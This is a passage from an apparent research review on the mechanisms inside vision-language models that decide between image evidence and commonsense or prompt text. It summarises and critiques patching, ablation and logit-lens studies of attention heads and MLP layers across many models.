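Both can happen if the layer always favours "red", but less so when "red" is already ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it favours "red" by 2 logits in the "here" run, where "blue" is leading, and by 1 logit in the "usually" run, where "red" is leading:

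- Inserting the "usually" output into the "here" run replaces a push of 2 with a push of 1. "Blue" gets further ahead, which gives the layer a negative restoration score.
- Removing the layer from the "usually" run lowers the lead of "red" by 1, so "blue" wins wherever that lead was smaller than 1.
- Removing the layer from the "here" run only helps "blue", so no "here" answer flips.

Such a layer would steadily push towards commonsense and partly counteract whichever word is ahead. The last MLP layer may well behave like this in several models. On the odd scenes from WHOOPS!, its restoration score was between −0.10 and −0.29 in four of the five models and +0.24 in Qwen-VL 7B.

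In the counts by Ortu and colleagues, the last MLP layer of LLaVA-NeXT favoured the commonsense word more often than any other MLP layer did. The image word was usually ahead there, so part of that preference could come from the layer counteracting whichever word is ahead. But the removals suggest that another part would remain even if the commonsense word, "moon", were ahead.

### Are the MLP layers only amplifiers?

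Lietzow and colleagues think that attention heads select commonsense knowledge and MLP layers only amplify it afterward. They point out that removing MLP layers mostly has weaker effects than removing heads, and that the effects shrink from the smaller to the larger model in both the Qwen-VL and PaliGemma families.

The order of the layers also fits this reading. Six of the nine promoting heads in Qwen-VL 3B and 18 of the 21 in Qwen-VL 7B come before the model's first promoting MLP layer, so the MLP layers can respond to most of the heads' output.

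But a weak effect could come from either an amplifier or a source that supplies only part of the answer. Researchers could test which it is by removing the promoting heads and measuring how strongly the MLP layers still favour "red" over "blue". Most of that preference would disappear if the layers only amplify the heads' output, but some should remain if they retrieve the colour from their own weights. This assumes that other heads still pass on the information that the question is about strawberries.

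The comparison with heads may also understate what MLP layers contribute. An MLP layer at the last position might have little to add if MLP layers at the word "strawberry" have already retrieved "red" and a head has copied it from there. Removing the head would then have a much larger effect than removing the MLP layer at the last position, even though the knowledge came from MLP layers. Ortu and colleagues changed MLP layers only at the last position, as did Lietzow and colleagues, so their results can't rule this out.

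*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports a larger role for MLP layers in a different kind of conflict. Its dataset, CLEVR-CONFLICT, pairs images with text statements that contradict them. LLaVA-v1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) follows the image in 9.2% of cases, and Qwen2.5-VL does so in 80.7%. Replacing MLP outputs in the layers where each model commits to an answer flipped 73.3% of the cases in which Qwen had followed the text, but 23.4% of those in which LLaVA had.

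The two percentages are calculated from very different numbers of cases. Qwen follows the text in at most 19.3% of all cases, so the flips make up at most about 14% of the whole dataset. For LLaVA, the corresponding maximum is about 21%. The MLP layers in Qwen may be more decisive when the model follows the text, but Qwen does so much less often than LLaVA.

These results contradict the amplifier reading less than the 73.3% suggests. The text answer is in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to retrieve it from an MLP layer's weights. The researchers also found that the MLP layers push towards the text answer only when conflicting text is present, and they too call the MLP a "context-dependent amplifier". Their experiment does cast doubt on the idea that such amplification must be weak. A layer that only strengthens an existing signal can still determine which answer the model gives if the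 two answers are close in score.

### MLP layers at the name or picture of the subject

Paraselli and colleagues examined MLP layers at earlier positions. They began each prompt with a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then presented the tower either by name or in a photograph and asked where it is. The remembered answer is "Paris" and the answer from the prompt is "Tokyo". The photograph only shows which building the question is about, so the conflict is between memory and text rather than between memory and image.

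The dataset has 37,970 pairs of a subject and a false statement, covering celebrities, buildings and artworks. For each of seven models, the researchers kept only those pairs where the model recognised the picture and knew the true answer when the prompt contained no falsehood. That left more than 1,000 pairs per model. Some of the results, as the share of answers from memory:

| Model | Question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
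|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Who made this artwork? | 3.95% | 52.19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | When was this celebrity born? | 2.11% | 2.11% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Which country is this building in? | 2.23% | 83.04% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Which country is this building in? | 3.59% | 2.94% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Which country is this building in? | 88.76% | 98.88% |

The first row uses 228 examples. When the prompt names the painting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives the remembered artist in 9 of them and the false one in nearly all the others. When the prompt shows the painting, the model gives the remembered artist in 119. The difference varies a lot by model and question, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows none for birth years. Ministral-3-8B usually gives the remembered answer about buildings, whether the prompt names or shows them.

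To see whether MLP layers are responsible, the researchers removed them at the positions of the name or the picture, five consecutive layers at a time. They measured

$$M = \log P(\text{remembered answer}) - \log P(\text{answer from the prompt})$$

With a picture, removing early MLP layers moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B strongly towards the prompt's answer. In Ministral-3-8B, removing layers 9 to 14 caused the largest shift. With a name, removing the same layers had much less effect. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers at the picture retrieve the remembered fact, and that those at the name contribute little to retrieving it during a conflict.

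This is reasonable, but the removal may also stop the model from recognising the building, because the model needs MLP layers at the image tokens to work out what the picture shows. If it no longer recognised the Eiffel Tower, it couldn't recall Paris, but it could still answer "Tokyo", because the prompt gives facts about only one building. The researchers checked that few answers were neither "Paris" nor "Tokyo", but a model that had stopped recognising the tower would pass that check. Asking the model to name the building after the same removal would show whether it had lost the fact or only the ability to recognise the tower.

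### How a false statement reaches the MLP layers

The small effect of removing MLP layers at a name has two possible explanations. MLP layers might always retrieve less from a name than from a picture, or attention to the false statement might suppress what they retrieve. Paraselli and colleagues tested the second explanation in two steps.

First, they stopped the name's positions from attending to the false statement in every layer from the first up to a chosen one, and left all other attention unchanged. The models shifted strongly towards "Paris", so the name's positions normally take in something from the statement that makes "Paris" less likely.

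Then they blocked the same attention again, but restored the MLP outputs at the name to their values from the unblocked run. This removed most of the shift. If attention had affected the answer without going through these MLP layers, the shift would have remained. With a picture, blocking attention caused only a small shift, and restoring the MLP outputs made little difference.

The experiment shows rather convincingly that the false statement works largely through the MLP layers at the name. It is less clear whether the statement makes these layers write less "Paris" or more "Tokyo", because either would lower $M$. The earlier removals favour the first explanation. If these layers were writing a lot of "Tokyo", removing them should have made "Paris" more likely, but removing five at a time had little effect.

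For the blue strawberry, this suggests one way the image could influence the answer well before the last position. The word "strawberry" usually comes after the picture in the prompt, so attention at that word could bring in "blue" and suppress the retrieval of "red". Late heads would then have little "red" to copy. Removing MLP layers at the word "strawberry", and separately blocking attention from that word to the picture, would test this.

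### Does the model recognise the picture too late?

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference between names and pictures to timing. A name is available from the first layer, so attention can quickly connect it with the false statement about the same building. The model takes longer to recognise a picture, and by the time it could connect the picture with "Eiffel Tower" in the statement, the MLP layers have already retrieved "Paris".

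They take the idea of late recognition from *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), which studied factual questions without any conflict. Fourteen models answered questions about subjects they could identify in a picture. Eleven did worse than the corresponding text-only model (or, in some cases, the same model) did when given the subject's name. LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), for example, answered 19% correctly, while the text-only model it is built on answered 30%.

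In LLaVA-type models, much of this loss seems to occur because the model recognizes the pictured object late. Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the object from the residual stream at the question tokens in three LLaVA models. The classifiers did poorly in early layers and improved sharply only in the middle to late ones. By then, the early MLP layers that a text-only model uses to recall facts have already run.

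The researchers also recorded early MLP outputs from the text-only model while it processed the subject's name, then inserted them into the LLaVA models. They tested questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. On average, the insertion corrected 35% of the answers, which is good evidence that the LLaVA models lacked something these outputs contain. But the method used the text-only model's answer to choose where to insert the outputs, which gives it an advantage. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%.

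This explanation seems odd for the models that Paraselli and colleagues studied, though, because Venhoff and colleagues found early recognition in two of the three main ones, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifiers worked well in all layers, and adding noise to the picture showed that early MLP layers were involved in recalling facts, as they are when the model is given a name. The classifiers only had to distinguish 50 object categories, which is easier than recognising a particular painting, but the noise experiment used pictures of specific subjects from Wikipedia.

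Late recognition also has opposite effects in the two papers. It makes the LLaVA models worse at recalling a fact, but it supposedly makes models answer from memory more often when the image conflicts with commonsense. Both can be true only if recognition happens late enough to avoid suppression but early enough for some MLP layers to retrieve the fact.

### What back-patching adds

Paraselli and colleagues tested the timing directly with *back-patching*, which copies activations from a later layer into an earlier one, giving the model a second chance to use them. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had used back-patching on text-only models, where it often corrected wrong answers to questions that require two facts in sequence.

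The researchers ran the model without the false statement, recorded activations at the image tokens in the second half of the model, and inserted them into the first layer. The model then gave the remembered answer much less often, in the end almost as rarely as when given a name. This is consistent with the model now recognising the picture early enough to connect it with the false statement.

However, late activations are unusual input for the first layer, so this too might just make the picture harder to recognise, and the model would again give the only answer the prompt offers. A useful control would be to insert activations from a photograph of another building. If the model still answered "Tokyo" as often, the change would have little to do with recognising the Eiffel Tower.

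Another result suggests that timing isn't the whole explanation. The researchers asked three models to write down the subject's name before reasoning and answering, which should help because the name is then available as text. But the models still answered from memory more often when given a picture than when given a name, by 27 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 31 in Ministral-3-8B and 16 in Gemma-3-12B. The difference shrank in Gemma-3-12B because the model answered from memory more often when given a name.

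The form of the information may matter more than its speed. In a further experiment, the false statement appeared next to a photograph and referred to "the entity pictured" instead of using the name. This reversed the pattern, so questions with a name led to more answers from memory and questions with the same photograph led to fewer. A different photograph of the same subject had a weaker effect. Two identical photographs are easy to match even before the model has identified what they show, while matching a name with a photograph requires a common representation. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B might recognise a picture early but still represent it in a form that attention can't easily match with a name.

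Gemma-3-27B shows that a model can overcome this, with only small differences between names and pictures. It answers from memory less often with a picture than with a name in four of the eight categories, more often in one and equally often in three. When the researchers blocked attention to the false statement, the model shifted towards the remembered answer with both names and pictures, so the statement seems to suppress retrieval in both cases. Size alone doesn't explain the small differences, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B still answers from memory about a building's country in 55.51% of cases with a picture and 35.17% with a name. Recall without a conflict doesn't explain them either, since Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B each did equally well with pictures and names in the tests by Venhoff and colleagues.

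### Do late MLP layers hold commonsense or word statistics?

An MLP layer could favour "moon" without representing anything about wolves. "Howling at the moon" is a common phrase, and a model trained on many examples of it can complete it from the words alone. Several of the memories that Geva and colleagues list complete phrases in a similar way. For instance, one value in layer 16 favours "line", and its key responds to text such as "ship of the".

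*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes an extreme case in a simplified transformer, where one matrix replaces the MLP layer:

$$W_F = \sum_{v}\sum_{u} \log \pi_b(u \mid v)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(v)^{\top}$$

Here $\pi_b(u \mid v)$ is the probability that word $u$ follows word $v$, and $w_E(v)$ and $w_U(u)$ are the vectors for the input and output words. Given the vector for $v$, the matrix returns the log-probability of every next word. It is a memory in the same sense as an MLP layer, but it contains only statistics about pairs of words, so after "the" it would raise the probability of the same words whether the sentence was about a wolf or a strawberry.

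Late MLP layers in real models surely do more than predict the next word from the previous word, since Geva and colleagues found that keys in upper layers respond more to topics than to that word. But an association between a topic and a word is still less than knowledge of what colour strawberries are. The distinction isn't sharp, because language models learn most of their commonsense by predicting words, but one can test how far a layer's preference extends beyond familiar phrases.

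The easiest test is to change the subject and keep the phrase. If a layer favours "moon" just as strongly after "The singer is howling at the", it is probably completing a phrase. A second test is to keep the wolf but remove the familiar phrase, for example by rewording the sentence to be about what a wolf faces as it howls at night. A layer that stores some information about wolves should still favour "moon".

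Cases where common phrases and facts disagree would be even more informative. "Black sheep" is a stock phrase, but most sheep are white. Researchers could show a model a picture of a blue sheep, ask what colour sheep usually are, and compare how much each late MLP layer raises "white" and "black". A layer that only links words that often occur together might raise "black" more, while a layer that contributes knowledge about sheep should raise "white" more. The existing experiments compare only "white" with "blue", so they can't distinguish these two kinds of layer.

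The recoloured objects make it less likely that a late MLP layer favours the true colour just by raising frequent colour words. The false colours are common too, so the layer would at least need to link "red" with strawberries to favour the true colour consistently. The wolf sentence and others like it in WHOOPS-AHA! lack even this limited control, since the commonsense ending is often also the more familiar phrase.

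## At which layers and token positions is the answer settled?

The answer seems to be settled mostly at the last token position, in the second half of the layers. Around the middle of the model, the colour of a recoloured object is still encoded mainly in the image tokens, where later layers can read it.

### Which answer leads at each layer?

Golovanevsky and colleagues tracked the two answers through three models on Visual CounterFact using *early decoding*, which applies the logit lens to the residual stream at the last token position after each layer.

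When LLaVA-NeXT gets a picture of a blue strawberry and a question about "most" strawberries, the probability of "red" rises in the middle to late layers, and "blue" often overtakes it in the last layers. When the question is about "this" strawberry, "blue" is clearly ahead by the middle layers, and "red" has only a small peak later.

The researchers also counted how often the lead changes under the "most" question. The last two columns are averages over only the colour examples in which it changes.

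| Model | Lead changes (colour) | Lead changes (size) | Changes to the image answer | Changes to the commonsense answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 58% | 57% | 1.24 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2-VL | 25% | 23% | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Janus-Pro | 11% | 34% | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Changes in the two directions must alternate, so the difference between the last two columns is the net shift. In LLaVA-NeXT, the net shift toward the image answer is 0.45 per example with a change, or about 26% of all colour examples. The net shift is about 18% toward the image answer in Qwen2-VL and about 2% away from it in Janus-Pro.

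Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that models start from commonsense and turn to the image later. This fits LLaVA-NeXT fairly well but Janus-Pro poorly. Janus-Pro gets 57% of these colour questions wrong, yet the leading answer changes across layers in only 11% of examples. If most of its wrong answers name the false colour, that colour must usually have led from the start. An early lead may also be weak evidence, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers.

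### Crossovers in ten models

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied the same competition in ten models of up to 72 billion parameters. They asked "What color is the strawberry?", which calls for the image answer. They tracked six spellings of each colour, for example with a capital letter or a space in front, while Golovanevsky and colleagues had tracked two. In BLIP-2, the image answer ranks 170th on average among possible next words when counting one spelling, and about third when counting all six.

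They define the *crossover* as the first layer at which the image answer overtakes the commonsense answer and stays ahead in the next layer. For colour, the averages are:

| Model | Crossover (share of depth) | Image answer ahead at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 7B | 36% | 91% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 40% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42% | 91% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 60% | 96% |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 92% |
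| InternVL2 8B | 66% | 58% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71% | 75% |
| InternVL2 26B | 37% | 87% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 57% | 96% |

An early crossover doesn't make a model more likely to follow the image. LLaVA-OneVision crosses over much later than LLaVA-NeXT but ends with the image answer ahead more often. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that larger models cross over earlier. This is true of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, but the larger LLaVA-1.5 model crosses over later than the smaller one.

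The depth also depends on the kind of conflict. With the resized objects, Qwen2-VL 7B crosses over at 64% instead of 71%, and InternVL2 8B at 55% instead of 66%. The size results are less reliable, though. When the models were asked which object is smaller instead of which is bigger, their answers agreed with their earlier ones only about half the time, so the models may be responding to keywords.

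The wording matters less for colour. Across eight phrasings in three models, the same answer led in 94% of cases. But all eight phrasings ask about the picture, so this result doesn't cover questions about "most" strawberries, where LLaVA-NeXT often changes its answer only in the last layers.

In LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2 8B, the image answer is also unlikely to be the next word, with an average rank between 69 and 559 at the last layer. These models may begin their reply with a different word, such as "The", in which case the lens compares two colours that the model isn't about to produce.

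The crossover shows where a lead becomes visible, which may be well after the layers that caused it. Steering the models worked better in much earlier layers, which is consistent with this.

### Does the model miss the colour when it answers "red"?

A model that answers "red" when shown a blue strawberry may have failed to encode the blue. To test this, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured the distance between a model's internal vectors for the altered picture and for the ordinary one, three quarters of the way to the crossover. If the model had failed to encode the colour, the distance should be smaller when it answers "red" than when it answers "blue". In nine of the ten models it isn't significantly smaller, and in three of those it is significantly larger. The exception is LLaVA-1.5 7B, where the distance is 20% larger when the answer matches the image.

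Simple classifiers trained on the internal vectors of seven models already separate the cases well about 10% of the way through the layers, with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The classifiers' average confidence differs by at most 0.022 between pictures where the model follows the image and pictures where it doesn't.

So it is unlikely that most of these errors happen because the colour never reached the language model. It is less certain that the classifiers detect the colour itself, since they could pick up something that comes with it, such as traces of the editing. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained on specific colour labels would be a more direct test.

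Across the paper's seven models, the image answer's average lead over the commonsense answer at the last layer correlates strongly with how often the model follows the image (0.847), while the strength of the encoding doesn't (0.198). The high correlation is nearly true by definition, because a model counts as following the image when the image answer is ahead at the last layer. The low correlation isn't very informative, because there are only seven models and the distances used to measure encoding strength differ up to 47-fold between them, probably for reasons unrelated to colour.

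Individual pictures provide better evidence. Across 3,451 combinations of model and picture, encoding strength predicts the outcome barely better than chance (AUC 0.528). The difference between "blue" and "red" answers must therefore come mostly from how later layers use the colour.

### Replacing tokens in the middle layers

To find out which positions matter, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched the residual stream near the crossover. They kept the question and replaced the vectors from the altered picture with those from the ordinary one. They did this for 100 colour examples in each of nine models and counted how often the answer flipped from the image answer to the commonsense answer:

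| Positions replaced | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

The first row can't show that the crossover layers are special. Once every position has the vectors from the ordinary picture, the remaining layers do exactly what they would do for that picture, so the next word has to be the same as for a red strawberry, whichever layer is patched. The researchers nevertheless take this row as evidence that the layers they patched causally affect the answer.

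The flips also don't show that commonsense overrode the image, because "red" is now the colour in the picture. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that none of the 900 patched examples flipped from "red" to "blue".

The other rows show that replacing only the image tokens near the crossover has nearly the full effect in most models. The question tokens and the last position therefore have not yet fixed the answer, and later layers must still be reading the colour from the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL 7B, replacing the image tokens flips 57% of answers, while replacing all tokens flips 82%. Some of the colour information must already have moved to the text tokens in this model, but not enough to determine the answer on its own.

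### When does the last position become decisive?

Lietzow and colleagues patched the residual stream only at the last token position, one layer at a time, between their "here" and "usually" runs. For each model they identified a *critical window*, the shortest span of consecutive layers that accounts for at least 80% of the total rise in the restoration score. The windows are 7 to 16 layers long and start 52% to 76% of the way through the model.

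The table gives the first layer, counting from zero, at which patching flips half of the answers:

| Model | Number of layers | "Here" vector flips "usually" answers | "Usually" vector flips "here" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 36 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 32 | 12 | 31 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 26 | 13 | 25 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 42 | 31 | 40 |

In every model, the vector from the "here" run takes effect earlier, so Lietzow and colleagues conclude that image information is established before commonsense. The restoration scores also rise earlier in this direction, which supports their conclusion because the flip rates alone could reflect smaller margins among the "usually" answers.

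The order is less clear for the odd scenes from WHOOPS!. The "here" vector comes first by one to eight layers in four models, but in LLaVA-NeXT both directions reach 50% at layer 16, so the 19-layer gap in that model may be specific to colour questions.

This order is compatible with early decoding, where "red" often leads before "blue" does. Early decoding shows which word is ahead at a layer, while patching tests whether the vector at that layer is enough to change the final answer. "Red" can be ahead in the middle layers of a "usually" run, yet patching that vector into a "here" run can have little effect because later layers still use information from the word "here" and the blue picture.

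LLaVA-NeXT is an extreme case: for more than half of these pictures, the last position doesn't settle between "red" and "blue" until the last layer, layer 31. A patch after that layer always reproduces the other run's answer, because no layers follow it. After layer 30, patching in the "usually" vector still flips fewer than half of the "here" answers. The image tokens are normally the same in both runs, so the remaining difference can only come from what the last attention layer reads from the question tokens.

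### Why does patching the last position fail in one study and work in another?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write that patching the last position, the usual method for text-only models, doesn't work for vision-language models. The results of Lietzow and colleagues seem to contradict this. The claim also can't be true at every depth, since patching the last position after the final layer always works.

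Part of the difference is depth. In their illustrated examples, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 19 of 32 in InternVL2 and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. Lietzow and colleagues also changed the picture instead of the question, still patching only the last position, and the critical windows again started 52% to 76% of the way through the layers. Patching the last position can therefore transfer information about a changed picture, but mostly in later layers.

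Depth doesn't seem to explain everything, though. In Qwen-VL 7B, which also has 28 layers, the "here" vector flips half of the "usually" answers at layer 18. At the same layer of the closely related Qwen2-VL, inserting the vector from another picture flips at most 1%.

The likely explanation, which neither group tested, is that later attention can undo one of these patches more easily than the other. If the last position gets a vector from the red strawberry at a middle layer, the image tokens still show a blue one, so later heads can bring in "blue" again. A vector from the "here" question may instead lead later heads to retrieve the colour from the image tokens, which are unpatched and so supply the answer that the patch promotes.

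One could test this by separately patching the image tokens, the question tokens and the last position at every layer of one model, once with a changed picture and once with a changed question. With a changed picture, the effect of patching the image tokens should fall in the second half of the model as the effect of patching the last position rises.

A more direct test would patch the last position at a middle layer and then block all text positions from attending to the image in later layers. If reading the image in later layers undoes the patch, blocking it should make many more answers flip to "red". The test would also need a control that blocks attention without patching, since blocking may itself damage the answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) already uses most of the necessary tools. It blocks access to the image separately for question and answer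 positions, and it swaps the image content that attention reads.

### How does the picture's content reach the last position?

Information about an object is largely in the image tokens that cover it. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, replaced these tokens and their immediate neighbours with an average image token. LLaVA-1.5 then wrongly answered 87% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, such as "What is on the bed?". Replacing 40 random tokens changed none of the answers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that three other models rely on an object's own tokens to name and locate it.

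Image tokens take several layers to resemble words. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the logit lens decodes the tokens of a plate as "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. Neo and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5 the best layer for reading an object's name this way is on average the 26th of 33, where only 24% of the object's tokens give the right name. The model's crossover for colour comes earlier, at about layer 13 or 14, so attention heads can probably pass on useful information about a colour before most image tokens decode into the right word.

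To see when the last position reads an object's tokens, Neo and colleagues blocked its attention to them in different ranges of layers, using 100 questions:

| Layers blocked | Correct answers that remain |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100% |
| 5–14 | 99% |
| 11–20 | 90% |
| 15–24 | 82% |
| 21–31 | 89% |
| All | 67% |

The direct route matters most in the middle to late layers. Blocking it leaves two thirds of the answers unchanged, presumably because the information also arrives through other tokens. Salazar and colleagues caution that blocking a route shows how much damage this does, not whether the model normally uses that route.

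The question tokens can carry some of the picture's content. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe photographs and compared the objects it named with and without blocked attention. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1, though errors in their automatic comparison limit the score to about 0.8 in practice. When the words of the description couldn't attend to the image, the score was still 0.4, so the model could describe the main objects from the question tokens alone. The score was 0 when the question tokens couldn't attend to the image, and the model's output was mostly apologies for not being able to see one.

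Question tokens seem to carry colour information less well. Kaduri and colleagues also kept only the question tokens from the prompt "describe the image" and then asked yes/no questions about the picture. Accuracy on colour was 47%, no better than guessing, compared with 87% when the model had the full image. Adding the 5% of image tokens with the most attention raised it to 80%. The question tokens might carry more colour information if the original question had been about colour, but this result fits the patching experiments, in which replacing text tokens hardly changed the answer.

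In the same model, blocking attention to the image after layer 40 hardly affected the descriptions, and allowing it only in layers 20 to 40 was nearly enough. This seems at odds with the image-favouring heads of Ortu and colleagues, most of which are in the final layers and attend strongly to the image. However, the comparison by Kaduri and colleagues ignores attributes, so a blue strawberry described as red would count as a correct match. Attention to the image in late layers could also be redundant in ordinary descriptions but still matter when two answers are close.

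The image tokens also contain less useful information in late layers. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied these tokens' value vectors, which attention heads copy. In LLaVA-OneVision, the vectors get better at separating objects from the background up to layers 14 and 15 of 28, and then get much worse.

Attention to some image tokens in late layers even lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues found image token positions whose keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a token receives, hardly vary from image to image. Blocking attention to these positions in the last ten layers raised accuracy on POPE from 78.1% to 81.2%. A head in a late layer may therefore attend to image tokens without collecting information about what the image shows.

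As with the classifiers of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, the value vectors can contain information that the model fails to use. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking which of two images matches the style of a third. Directly comparing the images' value vectors gives the right answer in 81% of cases, while the model is right in 54%, barely better than guessing. In a third of all cases, the comparison is right and the model is wrong.

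Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, suggest that image information often becomes usable too late. They compared tasks that a model can do from a picture or from text, such as counting bananas in a photograph or in a list. For each version, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that accounts for at least 80% of the model's performance. The sets for pictures and text barely overlap at the positions of the picture or list, but they overlap by 12% at the question and 38% at the last position.

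Even where the overlap is low, swapping the parts at the question and at the last position between the picture and text versions hardly affects performance. Swapping the parts that process the picture or the list ruins it. The model therefore seems to handle information that has left the image tokens much as it handles information from text.

The image tokens become similar to the corresponding text tokens only in later layers, after much of their information has moved to other tokens. Nikankin and colleagues used back-patching to copy image vectors from late layers into earlier ones, which raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the accuracy gap between image and text versions of the tasks. They reported results from the best pair of layers for each task, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new examples. Back-patching the text versions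 helped less in 79% of cases, so the gain doesn't come only from the additional processing.

For the blue strawberry, such a delay could favor "red", because MLP layers at the word "strawberry" may retrieve that color first. Back-patching the image tokens on Visual CounterFact would test this. If the delay matters, models that wrongly answer "red" to "What color is this strawberry?" should answer "blue" more often after back-patching.

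## Does the division hold when the image contradicts the words of the prompt?

The division doesn't seem to hold when the prompt itself contradicts the image. A small share of the attention heads still has a large effect on the answer, but some of these heads push it towards the image and others towards the text.

When a photograph of a dog has the caption "a photo of a cat", both answers are in the input. This case helps to separate two explanations that fit the blue strawberry equally well. If attention layers favour images specifically, they should support "dog" over "cat". If they favour any information in the input over knowledge stored in the weights, they should support both answers.

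### Captions that contradict the picture

Whether a vision-language model favours the text or the image when they disagree depends on the model and the pictures. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models and concluded that they have "blind faith in text". Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found more variation when they gave four models pictures with false captions and asked either what the picture shows or what the caption says. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did much worse on questions about the caption, so they leaned towards the image. Qwen2.5-VL did well on both questions with photographs from Pascal VOC, but on CIFAR-10 it named the pictured object in only 34.5% of cases and the object in the caption in 98.3%.

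CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so the image may have been weak evidence there. A blurring experiment in *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) supports this. As the pictures became more blurred, Qwen3-VL's accuracy without text fell from 85.4% to 65.1%. With contradicting text, the share of answers that matched the image fell from 47.3% to 3.2%. The model could still recognise most of the blurred pictures, but it almost never answered from them when the text contradicted them.

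In the models that Hua and colleagues studied, simple classifiers could read both the pictured object and the caption's object from the internal vectors after the early layers, whichever one the question was about. The models' failures therefore didn't come from losing one of the two answers. Hua and colleagues then clustered the vectors by similarity. In Qwen2.5-VL, the clusters for Pascal VOC matched the source that the question named, while the clusters for CIFAR-100 matched the caption for both questions.

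Across all models and datasets, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with how much better the last layer's clusters matched the right source than the wrong one. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the model predicts its next word from a last-layer vector, so examples in which it answers "cat" should have similar vectors there anyway.

To find out which heads shift the preference, Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head at a time at the last token position by factors from −10 to 10. Three heads in Qwen2.5-VL stood out. The table gives accuracy when the factor is 10:

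| Head amplified | Pascal VOC, image question | Pascal VOC, caption question | CIFAR-10, image question | CIFAR-10, caption question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| Router head (layer 11) | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% | 98.1% |
| Image promotion head (layer 19) | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| Caption promotion head (layer 13) | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 99.3% |

The image promotion head pushes the model's answer towards the image even when the question is about the caption, and the caption promotion head does the reverse. The router head pushes the answer towards whichever source the question is about. Hua and colleagues found all three heads on Pascal VOC. The two promotion heads had the same kind of effect on all four other datasets, so they aren't tied to particular objects. The router head was a little less consistent, as amplifying it lowered accuracy by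 4.9 points on questions about captions that describe a bird's colour.

No head writes ten times its normal output in an unaltered model, so the table shows which answer a head's output supports rather than how much the answer normally depends on it. Still, if attention heads favored the image, we wouldn't expect one to support the caption. The router head also resembles the promoting heads that Lietzow and colleagues found, which support "red" or "blue" depending on whether the question contains "usually" or "here". Like them, it may just be responding to the wording of the question.

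In a follow-up, *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) removed or swapped the labels that mark the image and the caption in the prompt. Three models could still report what was in the image, but their accuracy on questions about the caption fell to about chance. Image tokens differ so much from text tokens that a simple classifier separates them perfectly before the first layer. A head can therefore find the image without a label, but this difference doesn't help it tell the caption from other text. Among the eleven models in the paper, the larger ones were generally better at reporting the requested source, and Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were nearly perfect with the labels in place. Some of the confusion in the earlier paper may therefore be specific to small models.

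### Heads that drive or resist a false premise

The question itself can also contradict the image, for instance by presupposing an object that isn't in the picture. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built MMMC, a dataset of such conflicts, in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* to measure the effect of every attention head in five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

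They ran each picture with two questions, one with a false premise and one neutral. For an input $x$, the lead of the false answer is

$$A(x) = \log P(\text{false answer} \mid x) - \log P(\text{true answer} \mid x)$$

They then replaced the output of one head $h$ in the false-premise run with its output from the neutral run, and averaged the change over 256 examples:

$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[A(x_i) - A\left(x_i^{\,h \leftarrow \text{neutral}}\right)\right]$$

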